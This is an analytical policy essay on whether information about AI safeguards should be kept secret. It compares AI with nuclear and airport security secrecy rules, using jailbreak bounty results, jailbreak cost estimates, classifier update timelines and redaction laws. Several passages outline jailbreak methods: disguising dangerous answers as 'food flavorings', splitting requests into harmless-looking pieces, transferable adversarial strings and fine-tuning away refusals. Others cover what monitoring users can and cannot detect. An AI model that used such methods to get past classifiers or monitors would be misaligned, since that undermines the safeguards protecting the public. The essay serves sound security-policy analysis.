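Aitel suggested that anyone who wanted to know how hard it was to find software flaws try paying someone to do it. He put the going rate somewhere between the wages of a gas-station attendant and those of a first-year lawyer. AI companies now do this through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they report.

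*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bounty program that Anthropic ran on an early set of classifiers. The company received 800 applications and invited 405 people. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get detailed answers to ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. None found a universal jailbreak.

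In February 2025, Anthropic opened a later version to the public for a week. Anthropic reported that 339 people took part and held more than 300,000 conversations with the model over roughly 3,700 hours. Four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. So a safeguard that looks solid after thousands of hours of testing can still fail when new people try it, and a single success is enough to let others bypass it if that person shares the method.

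Payments have since gone up. For a newer generation of classifiers, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports maximum payments of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. The paper counted an answer as a success if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that outside bounty hunters had spent over 1,000 hours on its cybersecurity classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Another outside tester tried 30 publicly known techniques on single harmful requests, and none worked. But UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief first round of testing.

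Government testers have generally done better than the crowds. UK AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The Star reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) that the institute's testers had recently got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and obtained hacking advice in about six hours.

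The time each break took is more informative than the record of breaking every system, which on its own seems to confirm the first premise. UK AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that unlocked forbidden answers about biology on the earlier model. Doing the same on the later model took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute expected a novice to need far longer.

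The figures also vary by topic and type of model. The summary of a talk by one of the institute's researchers, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), reports that safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours to break, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than hosted ones. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The amount of work the company had put into its safeguards mattered most.

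In public contests, success depends heavily on the difficulty of the target. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, and the training company Hack The Box held a ten-day contest in September 2025. In *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) report that 504 people registered and 217 took part. About 98% of the active players solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. The organisers built these puzzles for the contest, so the percentages are weak evidence about any commercial model.

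UK AISI and leading AI companies sponsored a larger contest in March and April 2025, which used real models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes attacks on 22 of them, working as agents that could use tools and take actions. Participants made 1.8 million attempts and caused more than 60,000 policy violations, a success rate of a little over 3%. An attacker who succeeds about one time in thirty can keep trying a chatbot until an attempt works, but an intruder at a nuclear plant with the same odds would probably be killed first.

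Contests to jailbreak AI models have become routine. In October, Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company was offering $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak models from leading AI companies.

### Fifty-eight dollars or fourteen thousand

The most direct measurement of what it takes to find a weakness comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried the same 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks on four leading models in July 2026, followed by 500 assembled by experts. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

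| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 that experts assembled | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | At least $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | At least $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is a statistical estimate. The testers found nothing, so they calculated the minimum an attacker using their method would probably have to spend.

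Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. If a fraction *p* of random jailbreaks work on a model and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For Grok 4.5, *p* is 0.063, so 50 attempts would have about a 96% chance of success. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the chance is about 60%. For the two models on which none of the 1,000 jailbreaks worked, the true value of *p* could still be as high as about 0.003, which would give an attacker up to a 14% chance with 50 attempts.

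The test left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, and these can be more powerful. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique of this kind that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. For an attacker with access to such a tool, the $14,000 figure may be too high. The gap between the models is still very large, and the testers found it with methods they had mostly adapted from public sources.

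This gap changes what the first premise implies. If anyone can find a universal jailbreak for $58, a law against revealing one protects almost nothing. But if finding one takes a government laboratory seven hours, or if a thousand hours of paid effort turn up nothing, a leak would give most attackers something they couldn't easily find themselves and save them nearly all of the work. Secrecy is therefore most useful to companies whose safeguards are already good, and it can't do much for the others.

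### The same flaw, or another one

These tests measured whether people could find a weakness, but not rediscovery in the strict sense, which means finding the same weakness that a company already knew about and was keeping secret. Two 2017 studies tried to measure rediscovery of ordinary software flaws.

In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in products such as web browsers and Google's Android phone system. They estimated that 15% to 20% of the flaws were found independently at least twice within a year. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied a private collection of over 200 exploits (working methods of attack) for flaws unknown to the software's makers. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection.

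The two figures differ partly because the studies examined different kinds of flaws. The Harvard team, Herr and colleagues, counted flaws that people had reported in heavily searched products, while RAND looked at flaws that skilled specialists had found and kept secret. Neither study could count people who rediscovered a flaw and kept quiet, so the true rates were probably higher. Even so, most secret flaws stayed secret for a year, in systems that anyone could test as often as they liked. Under the first premise, we would expect much faster rediscovery.

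Those rates describe people searching largely by hand, and AI has changed how people search. UK AISI found that models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in late 2023 and about half of them two years later. In 2025, it tested the first model that could complete any of the tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience. Anthropic now says its most advanced models excel at finding and exploiting software flaws. Ticong (2026) reported in November, in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, that OpenAI is also planning an AI-powered security sprint with outside researchers.

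As a result, rediscovery should become more common. Searching is faster, and two people who give the same code to the same model are likely to get overlapping lists of vulnerabilities, whereas two human experts may look in different places. Different models can also find the same vulnerabilities, as they did in the Fable 5 episode. The 2017 percentages are therefore probably out of date.

These figures may also measure the wrong thing for jailbreaks. An attacker doesn't need the specific jailbreak a company is hiding, because any other that unlocks the same answers will do. Keeping one weakness secret could gain the company nothing if there were fifty more like it. If the company has closed nearly all of them, the last one is worth hiding while engineers work on it. So the value of secrecy again depends on how many weaknesses remain.

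### What an attempt costs the attacker

Unlike bounty hunters, criminals don't have permission to attack. A company that runs its own model can record a suspicious series of requests, close the account and perhaps report the user. Anthropic says it aims to make any remaining universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale. For Fable 5 and models of similar ability, it keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

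Hosted AI is therefore less exposed than Swire's account of easy, repeated attacks suggests. Attackers may learn from each failed attempt, but they have to make it on the defender's system, where the defender can learn from it too.

The protection has limits. Bans don't keep everyone out, and an attacker in a country that doesn't cooperate has little to fear from the police. Companies can't see tests that someone runs on an open-weight model at home, and Timm and colleagues found that some techniques work across several models. But even a modest amount of extra effort for attackers matters, because someone who reads a leaked jailbreak can skip the long series of failed attempts that might have exposed them.

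Evidence from ordinary software supports this. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws whose discoverers had published everything at once with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack and made attacks spread faster and reach more targets. Publication would have made no difference if attackers had already known everything that was published.

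Swire had noticed something similar in 2001. Security experts told him that news of an attack often spread surprisingly slowly. Many attackers were following a script that somebody else had written, and they were stuck if a step failed. One expert routinely described flaws in enough detail for professionals to understand them, but not enough for the script-followers to use them. Most people who would like to misuse an AI model are presumably closer to the script-followers than to the staff of UK AISI.

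AI companies already impose some secrecy. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave describes the bounty programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for weapons-related jailbreaks. Researchers must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish their findings without the company's express consent. The companies evidently think a jailbreak is worth keeping quiet even after outsiders have found it by testing. The agreements bind only the people who sign them, much as SSI rules roughly bind "covered persons" but not passengers.

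### What insiders know

A person who knows how a safeguard works internally should be able to beat it in fewer attempts. The best evidence comes from joint testing by companies and governments, summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon. OpenAI gave UK AISI deep access to GPT-5 and to ChatGPT Agent, which can act on a user's behalf. The testers could use variants without the trained refusals and read the reasoning written by the system that monitored for danger. They found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI responded by changing its product, its enforcement and the training of its classifiers.

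The American testers at CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. The testers could take over a user's session about half the time by combining these vulnerabilities with a way of hijacking the agent. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. According to the summary, the testers' access and live signals from the classifiers helped them find more sophisticated weaknesses and OpenAI fix them faster.

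No comparison group ran the same tests without inside access, so these results can't show how much the access helped. UK AISI's testers are also unusually good and might have found several of the weaknesses without it. Still, the companies and the institute both thought the access useful enough to arrange. If the information helps a friendly tester, it would presumably also help a hostile one who obtained it through a leak. This applies most clearly to classifier training data and detailed test results, which a user can't infer from the model's answers.

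The key principle explains why a company shouldn't rely on hiding such material, but it doesn't imply that the company should publish it. Hall and colleagues make the same distinction when they accept secrecy as one measure among many.

### Where the camera stays hidden

Of all the information about AI safeguards, details of monitoring fit Swire's model best. Users can tell at once when a classifier blocks a request, but they see no sign that a request has been logged for later review. They may therefore learn no more about the monitoring from a thousand suspicious conversations than from one.

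This secrecy isn't perfect, because users can infer what a company detects from how it responds. If a company bans an account the day after a certain kind of request, the owner can guess what caused it, and a group that compares many bans can guess better. Swire described the same problem with the codes that Germany used in the Second World War. Once the Allies could read them, they had to avoid acting on every message, or the Germans would have realised their codes were broken. An AI company could delay its bans or vary them, but some dangerous users would then stay active for longer.

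Part of the method, including which patterns the company links across accounts, can still remain unknown for a long time because testing a public model doesn't easily reveal it. The first premise is therefore mostly false for monitoring, though it is mostly true for blocks that the user can see.

### Nuclear and aviation secrets that outsiders found

Some of the older secrets were not safe from rediscovery, although the comparison with AI also assumes they were. Keaton Mowery, Eric Wustrow and colleagues bought on eBay a government-surplus full-body scanner of a type that TSA had used at airports. Their *Security Analysis of a Full-Body Scanner* (2014) reports that the machine worked well against people who knew nothing about it, but that someone who could practise on one could get guns, knives and explosives past it. The researchers left some details out of the published version so that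 it would not serve as a recipe.

There were, then, real researchers like the hypothetical academic with a second-hand scanner. The machine's weaknesses had stayed hidden mostly because scanners were hard to get. Once the researchers had one in their laboratory, they could run as many tests as they liked, with no guard watching. A public AI model gives everyone that opportunity from the day it is released, although the provider of a hosted model can still monitor the tests.

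The other example, from 1979, concerned nuclear weapon design, which falls under much stricter rules than Safeguards Information. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, was about to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had pieced the explanation together from public sources and interviews. The government sued, and a federal judge ordered the magazine not to publish. About six months later, a local newspaper printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case and the article came out.

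So an outsider could work out even a secret about the hydrogen bomb without a leak in the ordinary sense. But to build a bomb, Morland's readers would still have needed the materials, a factory and a great deal of engineering. Similarly, someone who learns where a plant's alarms are still has to get past the guards. Someone with a working universal jailbreak faces fewer obstacles, because it gets the forbidden answers immediately, although they still have to do something with them. Rediscovery and leaks can therefore both do more damage in AI than in these cases.

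The government did not conclude from the *Progressive* case that nuclear secrecy was futile. Congress enacted section 147, the basis for protecting Safeguards Information, the following year.

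## How quickly AI safeguard information goes out of date

The second premise is that secrets in AI lose their value so quickly that secrecy rules have little left to protect. A secret can lose its value even if nobody rediscovers it. For example, if a company replaces the classifier that a jailbreak fooled, the jailbreak may stop working, and a leak would then do little harm.

Information about AI safeguards goes out of date at different rates. A particular way past a classifier may last only days after the company learns of it. A flaw in the classifier's design can last for most of a year, and the weaknesses of a model that people have downloaded last as long as anyone keeps a copy.

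### Four things that change separately

An attacker might want to know about the model, its classifiers, the policy on what to block, or the general design of the safeguards.

The company can retrain a classifier without changing the model or its trained refusals. The policy is the company's decision about which requests to block. Anthropic writes this policy as a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language, and uses it to generate the example conversations that train a classifier. The general design is how the parts fit together, such as whether a single classifier sees both the request and the answer.

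A secret about one part of an AI system can remain useful after another part changes. For example, someone who knows how a biology classifier works can still use that knowledge after a new model comes out, if the company puts the same classifier in front of it.

### Eighteen months of changes to Claude

Anthropic has announced many changes to the safeguards on its Claude models, so there is a public record of when they happened. The record starts in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, the first model the company released under stricter protections against weapons misuse. These protections included classifiers that at first covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

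The company expected to keep repairing its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), from the same month, adjusting a classifier to stop a new jailbreak can often take 1 to 10 days, while an attack that exposes a fundamental weakness may need a new kind of defence, which takes weeks to months.

By September 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out, Anthropic had halved the number of harmless requests that the classifiers wrongly flagged.

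Anthropic changed the design in January 2026. The original system had one classifier for the user's requests and another for the model's answers. An attacker could tell the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", and the answer would look harmless without the request, which the second classifier didn't receive. The new system has two stages. A check that takes little compute screens the model's internal activity in every exchange, and anything suspicious goes to a stronger classifier that examines both sides of the conversation. The company published the technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, on January 8.

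In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with safeguards that automatically block high-risk requests about hacking. The previous version, Opus 4.6, had no such blocking. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Launches Opus 4.7 AI Model* (2026), the company wanted to test the safeguards on a less capable model before releasing a stronger one widely.

The changes came faster after that stronger model, Fable 5, launched on June 9. Anthropic replaced the hacking classifier by June 30. Once the model was back on sale, the company published a detailed list of the hacking requests it meant to block and warned that the classifiers might change. Anthropic had set its biology classifier to block almost every biology question, but on August 7 its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a rewritten constitution and a retrained classifier. In the company's tests, this reduced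 the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%.

Fable 5.1 went on sale on September 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the policy change that came with it. Users could now have the model look for software vulnerabilities, but still not write code to exploit them. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the hacking safeguards intervened about 60% less often per session. The next version followed on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

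These dates give a rough lifetime for each part of the system.

| What changed | Dates of the versions | How long each earlier version lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Model | June 9, September 1 and November 9, 2026 | 84 and 69 days |
| Hacking classifier | June 9, June 30 and September 1, 2026 | 21 and 63 days |
| Biology classifier | June 9 and August 7, 2026 | 59 days |
| Policy on finding vulnerabilities | June 9 and September 1, 2026 | 84 days |
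| Design of the classifier system | May 2025 and January 2026 | About eight months |

The record covers only the changes that one company, Anthropic, chose to announce. Anthropic may well have retrained classifiers at other times without saying so, in which case the true lifetimes are shorter. The summer of 2026 was also unusual because the government had forced the company to take the model off sale.

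Still, the table supports the premise for classifiers. An exact description of one would have been out of date within one to three months. The model changed almost as often, but not every secret about an old version goes out of date when a new one is released. Anthropic kept selling Fable 5 after Fable 5.1 came out, and the August biology safeguards applied to both.

The broad outline of Anthropic's safeguards has hardly changed. In May 2025, the company relied on classifiers, review of past conversations, and special access for vetted users. It listed the same measures after Fable 5's return in the summer of 2026. But secrecy could do little to protect this outline, because Anthropic has published it.

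### Secrets that outlast the software

Some sensitive information isn't tied to a particular version of a model. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic asked biosecurity experts how someone might use AI to make a weapon. It then withheld the details of the threats it had focused on, to avoid making attempts more likely. Those details could remain dangerous for decades, because retraining a classifier doesn't change which steps in making a weapon are hardest.

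Some training data may also stay dangerous for a long time. To teach a classifier which answers to block, a company needs examples of such answers. Any accurate examples would still help a weapon-maker long after the company had discarded the classifier.

Test results can go out of date much sooner. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic warned that its large public test had used different classifiers from the ones it was about to deploy. The deployed ones were smaller and set to block fewer harmless requests, and the company could not guarantee that they would resist attacks as well. A thief who stole the detailed results would have learned about a system that no customer was using, although the methods that worked in the test might still have been worth trying on the deployed system.

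Information about safeguards may stay secret for longer when users can't see them act. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's announcement that Fable 5 would have some safeguards that users could not see, aimed at people using it to develop competing models. These safeguards would make Fable 5 less effective rather than pass the request to another model. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A user who doesn't know that a safeguard has acted has little reason to look for a way around it, and may not notice when the company changes it.

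### How often plants and airports change

The premise also needs the nuclear and aviation secrets to change slowly, which is only partly true.

NRC regulations require a nuclear plant to review every part of its security programme at least every 24 months. The plant can change its security plan without asking the NRC first if the change doesn't make the plan less effective, but it must report the change within two months. Outsiders can't easily tell how often plants do this, because the plans are Safeguards Information (SGI). Some security details, such as lock combinations, can change in an afternoon, while fences and buildings probably stay in place for decades.

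Airport screening rules can last for weeks or for almost two decades. On August 10, 2006, after British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives, TSA banned almost all liquids from the cabin overnight. It began to allow small bottles on September 26, less than seven weeks later. TSA also began requiring passengers to take off their shoes in August 2006, and it kept that rule until July 2025. Passengers had to follow both rules, so the rules were public and are an imperfect guide to the secret procedures behind them. But a screener's instructions from August 2006 went out of date about as fast as a Fable 5 classifier.

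Information about AI safeguards typically goes out of date much faster than information about nuclear plants. Much of what a hacker would want to know about a classifier will no longer be true next year, while most of what a saboteur would want to know about a plant probably will be.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose outsiders rediscover a secret at an average rate *r*, and updates make it obsolete at an average rate *u*. If these rates are constant and independent of each other, the chance that the secret is still both unknown and true after a time *t* is e^(−(*r*+*u*)*t*). The expected time until it is either rediscovered or obsolete is 1/(*r*+*u*), and the chance that rediscovery comes first is *r*/(*r*+*u*).

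The rates below are illustrative assumptions. At these rates, an outsider would find the weakness in the public AI model after ten months on average, and an update would remove it after three.

| Case | Rediscovery rate *r* | Obsolescence rate *u* | Expected life | Chance that rediscovery comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed site | 0.01 a year | 0.1 a year | 9.1 years | 9% |
| Public AI model | 0.1 a month | 0.33 a month | 2.3 months | 23% |
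| Public AI model, where removing the weakness takes three updates on average | 0.1 a month | 0.11 a month | 4.7 months | 47% |

The secret at the fixed site lasts nearly fifty times as long as the first AI secret, as one would expect from the premise.

But the AI secret is still worth keeping while it lasts. If someone leaked the weakness on the first day, attackers could use it for three months on average, until the update. If nobody leaks it, there is a 77% chance that the update comes before attackers can use it. Averaged over both outcomes, attackers can use the weakness for about three weeks, so secrecy shortens their access by more than two months.

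In this calculation, frequent updates also make secrecy more likely to succeed, because outsiders have less time to find the weakness before it disappears. This is a problem for anyone who relies on both of the first two premises, since rediscovery will spoil AI secrets less often if they expire faster.

When updates remove the weakness less reliably, as in the last row, the secret lasts about twice as long, but outsiders are also about twice as likely to find the weakness first. Attackers would then know about the weakness for nine months on average if it leaked on the first day, compared with a little over four months without a leak.

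The results depend heavily on *r*. Herr and colleagues' yearly estimate for ordinary software flaws works out to less than 0.02 a month. At that rate, with an update every three months, rediscovery would come before the update only about 5% of the time. But if outsiders can find a jailbreak within a day, as they probably can on the worst-defended models, the secret lasts about a day and rediscovery nearly always comes first.

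Real rates also change over time. Many people test a model in the week of its release, and better AI tools will speed up the search. Attackers share what they learn, so one rediscovery may help thousands of them, though some attackers may keep a discovery private for months. Rediscovery and updates aren't independent either, because a bounty hunter's report of the weakness may lead to the update.

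The calculation also leaves out a third way a secret can lose its value: other tools gain the same ability. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of hacking jailbreaks illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw that month would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even if nobody had fixed the model, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

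### When a weakness outlives the update

Whether the second or third row is more accurate depends on how often weaknesses survive updates. Developers don't seem to publish a count of those that do, so the evidence is indirect.

Much of the evidence suggests that particular jailbreak prompts don't work for long. Publicly known techniques failed on Fable 5, and UK AISI needed a new jailbreak for the later of the two models it compared. Companies can also block attacks similar to a known one. Anthropic describes having an AI model write many variations on a jailbreak, then training a classifier to block them all. Its research found that this greatly reduced the success of similar attacks but helped less against different kinds of attack.

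A weakness in the design is harder to remove. After testing its first classifiers further, Anthropic found that two broad kinds of attack still worked. One split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, for example by scattering them through a computer program, and had the model put them together. The other disguised the answer, as with the food flavourings. The company traced part of the problem to the system judging requests and answers separately, so it changed the system to judge them together instead of only retraining it. This cut the number of successful attempts by more than half, though some attacks of this sort presumably still got through.

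Under Anthropic's severity scale, raters can raise a jailbreak's score if it exploits something fundamental that will take a long time to fix.

Information about a weakness can go out of date for some users but not others, because a company may fix the weakness for only some accounts. Distillation means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its output. One common way to distill Claude relied on editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's reasoning. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic blocked this for new accounts on its programming interface but left existing accounts alone for the time being, to avoid breaking its customers' software. The technique was already public, but if it had been secret, knowledge of it would have been out of date for someone who signed up in September and still useful to someone who had signed up in August.

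Weaknesses can also carry over between developers' models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of odd-looking text that made those models answer harmful requests, then tried the strings on companies' hosted models. The attacks worked more than 80% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but only about 2% of the time against Anthropic's Claude 2. Those models are long out of date and lacked today's classifiers, but FAR.AI's 2026 test also found some carry-over between leading models.

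Information about a safeguard may still be worth keeping secret after one company updates its own. A technique that exploits how models learn to refuse may work on several companies' models, and the first company to fix it can't assume the others have. If a technique exploits a gap in one company's classifier, it is more likely to stop working once that classifier is replaced.

Adapting a jailbreak to a new question can also take work, even within a single system. In the public test of Anthropic's early classifiers, participants had to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Those who already had seven answers needed at least three more hours to get the last one. A leaked jailbreak would save an attacker a great deal of effort, but it might not work unchanged on the next question.

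### Copies that nobody can patch

Information about how to get past the refusals of a released open-weight model stays accurate indefinitely. Once people have downloaded the model, its developer can't recall or update their copies. The developer can publish a safer version, but people who want to misuse the model have no reason to switch.

In the calculation, *u* is zero for such a copy. At the assumed rediscovery rate of 0.1 a month, the secret lasts ten months on average, and the chance that outsiders eventually find it is 100%. The true rediscovery rate is probably higher, because people can test the copy in private.

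People who want to misuse a model they can download may not need a jailbreak. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the trained refusals from one of Meta's Llama 2 models by training it further, for less than $200. A rule that kept jailbreaks for such a model secret would protect very little. The obstacle to secrecy is that other people can rediscover the jailbreaks, which never go out of date.

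Secrecy may be more useful before a model is released. A developer that learns from a test that its model can help with a weapon can still retrain the model or decide not to release it. After release, keeping the result secret can only give people time to prepare defences outside the model. For example, if the model is good at finding flaws in a certain kind of software, the makers of that software might use a few weeks of secrecy to fix the flaws.

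Open-weight models can also make other companies' secrets go out of date sooner. Zou and colleagues showed that attackers can develop a technique in private on a copy of an open-weight model and then try it on a hosted model. Once an open-weight model can do a dangerous task, a jailbreak that gets a hosted model to do the same task gives an attacker little extra. No company can reverse this by updating its own product.

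### Short lives and short time limits

If most secrets about classifiers go out of date within a few months, a ten-year secrecy rule would mostly protect descriptions of systems that no longer exist, and researchers would have to wait for permission to discuss them. That is a good argument for secrecy that ends automatically after a short time. It is not by itself an argument for publishing the information at the start, when it is most useful to an attacker.

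Nuclear and aviation secrecy rules already set time limits on secrecy for some information, such as 10 days for nuclear shipment schedules and 12 months for most details of an airport's violations. They can therefore protect more than information that stays the same for decades. But their general rules have no automatic time limits, so anyone who copied those rules for AI would have to add some.

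A single time limit on secrecy would not suit all the information. Three months might be plenty for a classifier's threshold, but too short for a flaw that only a redesign can remove, and far too short for the details of how to make a weapon. The limit also shouldn't depend only on whether one company has fixed the problem, because another company's model may still have it. The nuclear rules deal with the same difficulty when one plant corrects a defect that other plants may share.

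Information that goes out of date quickly is also worth less effort to protect. If checking an engineer's background takes six weeks and the information is useful for ten, the engineer can use it for only four. A lighter check might protect the information less well, but it would let the people who fix weaknesses see it while it is still useful.

Publishing information is easier to justify once it is out of date. After Anthropic replaced its first classifiers, it described the two kinds of attack that had worked on them and gave examples of each. Other developers could then check their own systems for the same faults. If Anthropic had published the same description in the summer of 2025, it would have given attackers a guide to the safeguards then protecting Claude.

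## Who decides what is secret, and who checks behind the secrecy

Private ownership does not set AI apart from nuclear power or aviation, because companies run most American nuclear plants and all the major airlines. Their employees write many of the documents that the SGI and SSI rules protect, and their managers have the usual reasons for keeping failures quiet.

The government has more power over nuclear and aviation companies than over AI companies. A utility needs a licence from the NRC to run a reactor, and an airline needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration. The NRC and TSA define which information is secret, and their inspectors can see it. An American company needs no licence to release an AI model, and it mostly decides for itself what to withhold. Government testers see its safeguards because the company has agreed to let them.

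Inspection matters most here because a secrecy rule prevents rivals, academics and journalists from looking for mistakes in a company's test results, as they can when the results are published. Someone with access has to check the results instead.

### Mock attacks and smuggled weapons

Since 2005, federal law has required the NRC to evaluate security at each nuclear power plant, including through mock attacks, at least once every three years. NRC inspectors first go through the plant's defences in tabletop drills. A team trained in attack tactics then tries to reach a "target set", a group of components whose loss could damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Both sides use laser equipment instead of live ammunition, and a separate shift of guards protects the plant during the exercise. The plant must promptly deal with any serious weakness the exercise exposes.

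The mock attacks haven't always been realistic. In 2003, GAO reported in *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* that plants had brought in extra guards for them and that the attackers had no training in terrorist tactics. The next year, the industry hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the attackers, even though it also supplied the guards at about half of the plants. When Congress made the mock attacks a legal requirement, it told the NRC to limit conflicts of interest in them.

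The NRC reports the results of the exercises to Congress every year, but the public version leaves out details that would help a saboteur. Since 2006, the agency has also published the cover letters of its security inspection reports. A reader can learn from them that inspectors found a problem at a plant, but not what the problem was.

Undercover investigators from the office of the Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the Department of Homeland Security, test airport checkpoints by posing as passengers and trying to carry fake bombs and weapons through. The government keeps the results secret, but in June 2015 someone leaked one set to the press. Screeners had missed the items in 67 of 70 attempts. The Secretary of Homeland Security had already ordered changes after hearing the findings in private, and he reassigned TSA's acting head as soon as the story came out. So an inspector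 can prompt changes without making a weakness public, but it may take publicity for an official to be removed.

### When officials misuse the stamp

Officials have failures to hide too. TSA is the clearest example because it both runs the checkpoints and decides which facts about them are secret.

GAO examined those decisions in *Clear Policies and Oversight Needed for Designation of Sensitive Security Information* (2005). It found that TSA had no guidance beyond the regulation on what counted as SSI or who could designate it, and no system for checking whether staff had designated it correctly. By 2007, TSA had acted on all of GAO's recommendations.

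Better procedures didn't solve the problem. In a joint report published in May 2014, *Pseudo-Classification of Executive Branch Documents*, Republican and Democratic staff of the House Oversight Committee found that TSA had designated some information as SSI to avoid releasing it to the public. Officials had also repeatedly released information against the advice of the agency's own SSI office, without properly documenting why. The staff partly blamed the office's weak position inside TSA, which had moved it several times. They also credited TSA with significant improvements.

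Eight months later, the Inspector General, John Roth, made the same complaint. His office had audited computer security at New York's Kennedy airport, and TSA insisted on blacking out parts of the report as SSI. Roth thought the passages were harmless and appealed to the head of TSA without success. He published the report with the redactions and a protest that officials might be using the markings "to conceal negative information". Roth had full access to the information, but the agency he was inspecting controlled what he could tell the public.

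The best-known dispute over SSI involved a text message. In July 2003, TSA briefed its air marshals, the armed officers who travel on passenger flights, about a possible plot to hijack airliners. A few days later it sent them a text message cancelling missions from Las Vegas that required an overnight stay, apparently to save money on hotels. One of the marshals, Robert MacLean, thought this was dangerous and probably illegal. He complained to a supervisor and to the Inspector General's office, and when neither complaint worked, he told a reporter. Members of Congress objected, and within a day TSA reversed the decision.

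TSA had sent the message to ordinary mobile phones without marking it as SSI. It fired MacLean in 2006 for disclosing SSI, and only afterwards issued a formal order confirming that the message was SSI.

MacLean relied on the law that protects federal whistleblowers, which doesn't cover disclosures that are "specifically prohibited by law". In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for him by seven votes to two. The ban on disclosing SSI was in TSA's regulations, and the majority held that a regulation wasn't a "law" in this sense. The statute behind the regulations told TSA to write rules on secrecy but didn't itself prohibit disclosure. The government warned that the decision would endanger the public. As in the case of the Navy's maps, the Court replied that this was a problem for Congress or the President to solve.

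MacLean's protection therefore depended on how Congress had drafted the statute. If a new law on AI safeguards forbade disclosure directly, a federal tester who went to the press about a dangerous weakness could lose that defence. The ruling doesn't help employees of private companies, so they would need separate protection.

### The company decides what to black out

The closest thing AI has to a designation rule in force is a set of provisions on redaction. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model, meaning one trained with an exceptional amount of computing power. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims. In Europe, companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way of showing that they comply with the EU's AI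 Act. All three let companies redact sensitive passages from what they publish, but they differ in who sees the full text.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in June 2025 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | Trade secrets, the company's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with another law | Public safety, trade secrets, the privacy of staff or customers, or confidentiality under another law | Keeping safeguards effective, or protecting sensitive commercial information |
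| Must the company explain a redaction? | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | No | No |
| Who receives the full text? | Nobody routinely, but the company must keep it for five years | The Attorney General and the state's homeland security division, on request | The EU's AI Office, unless national security law prevents it |

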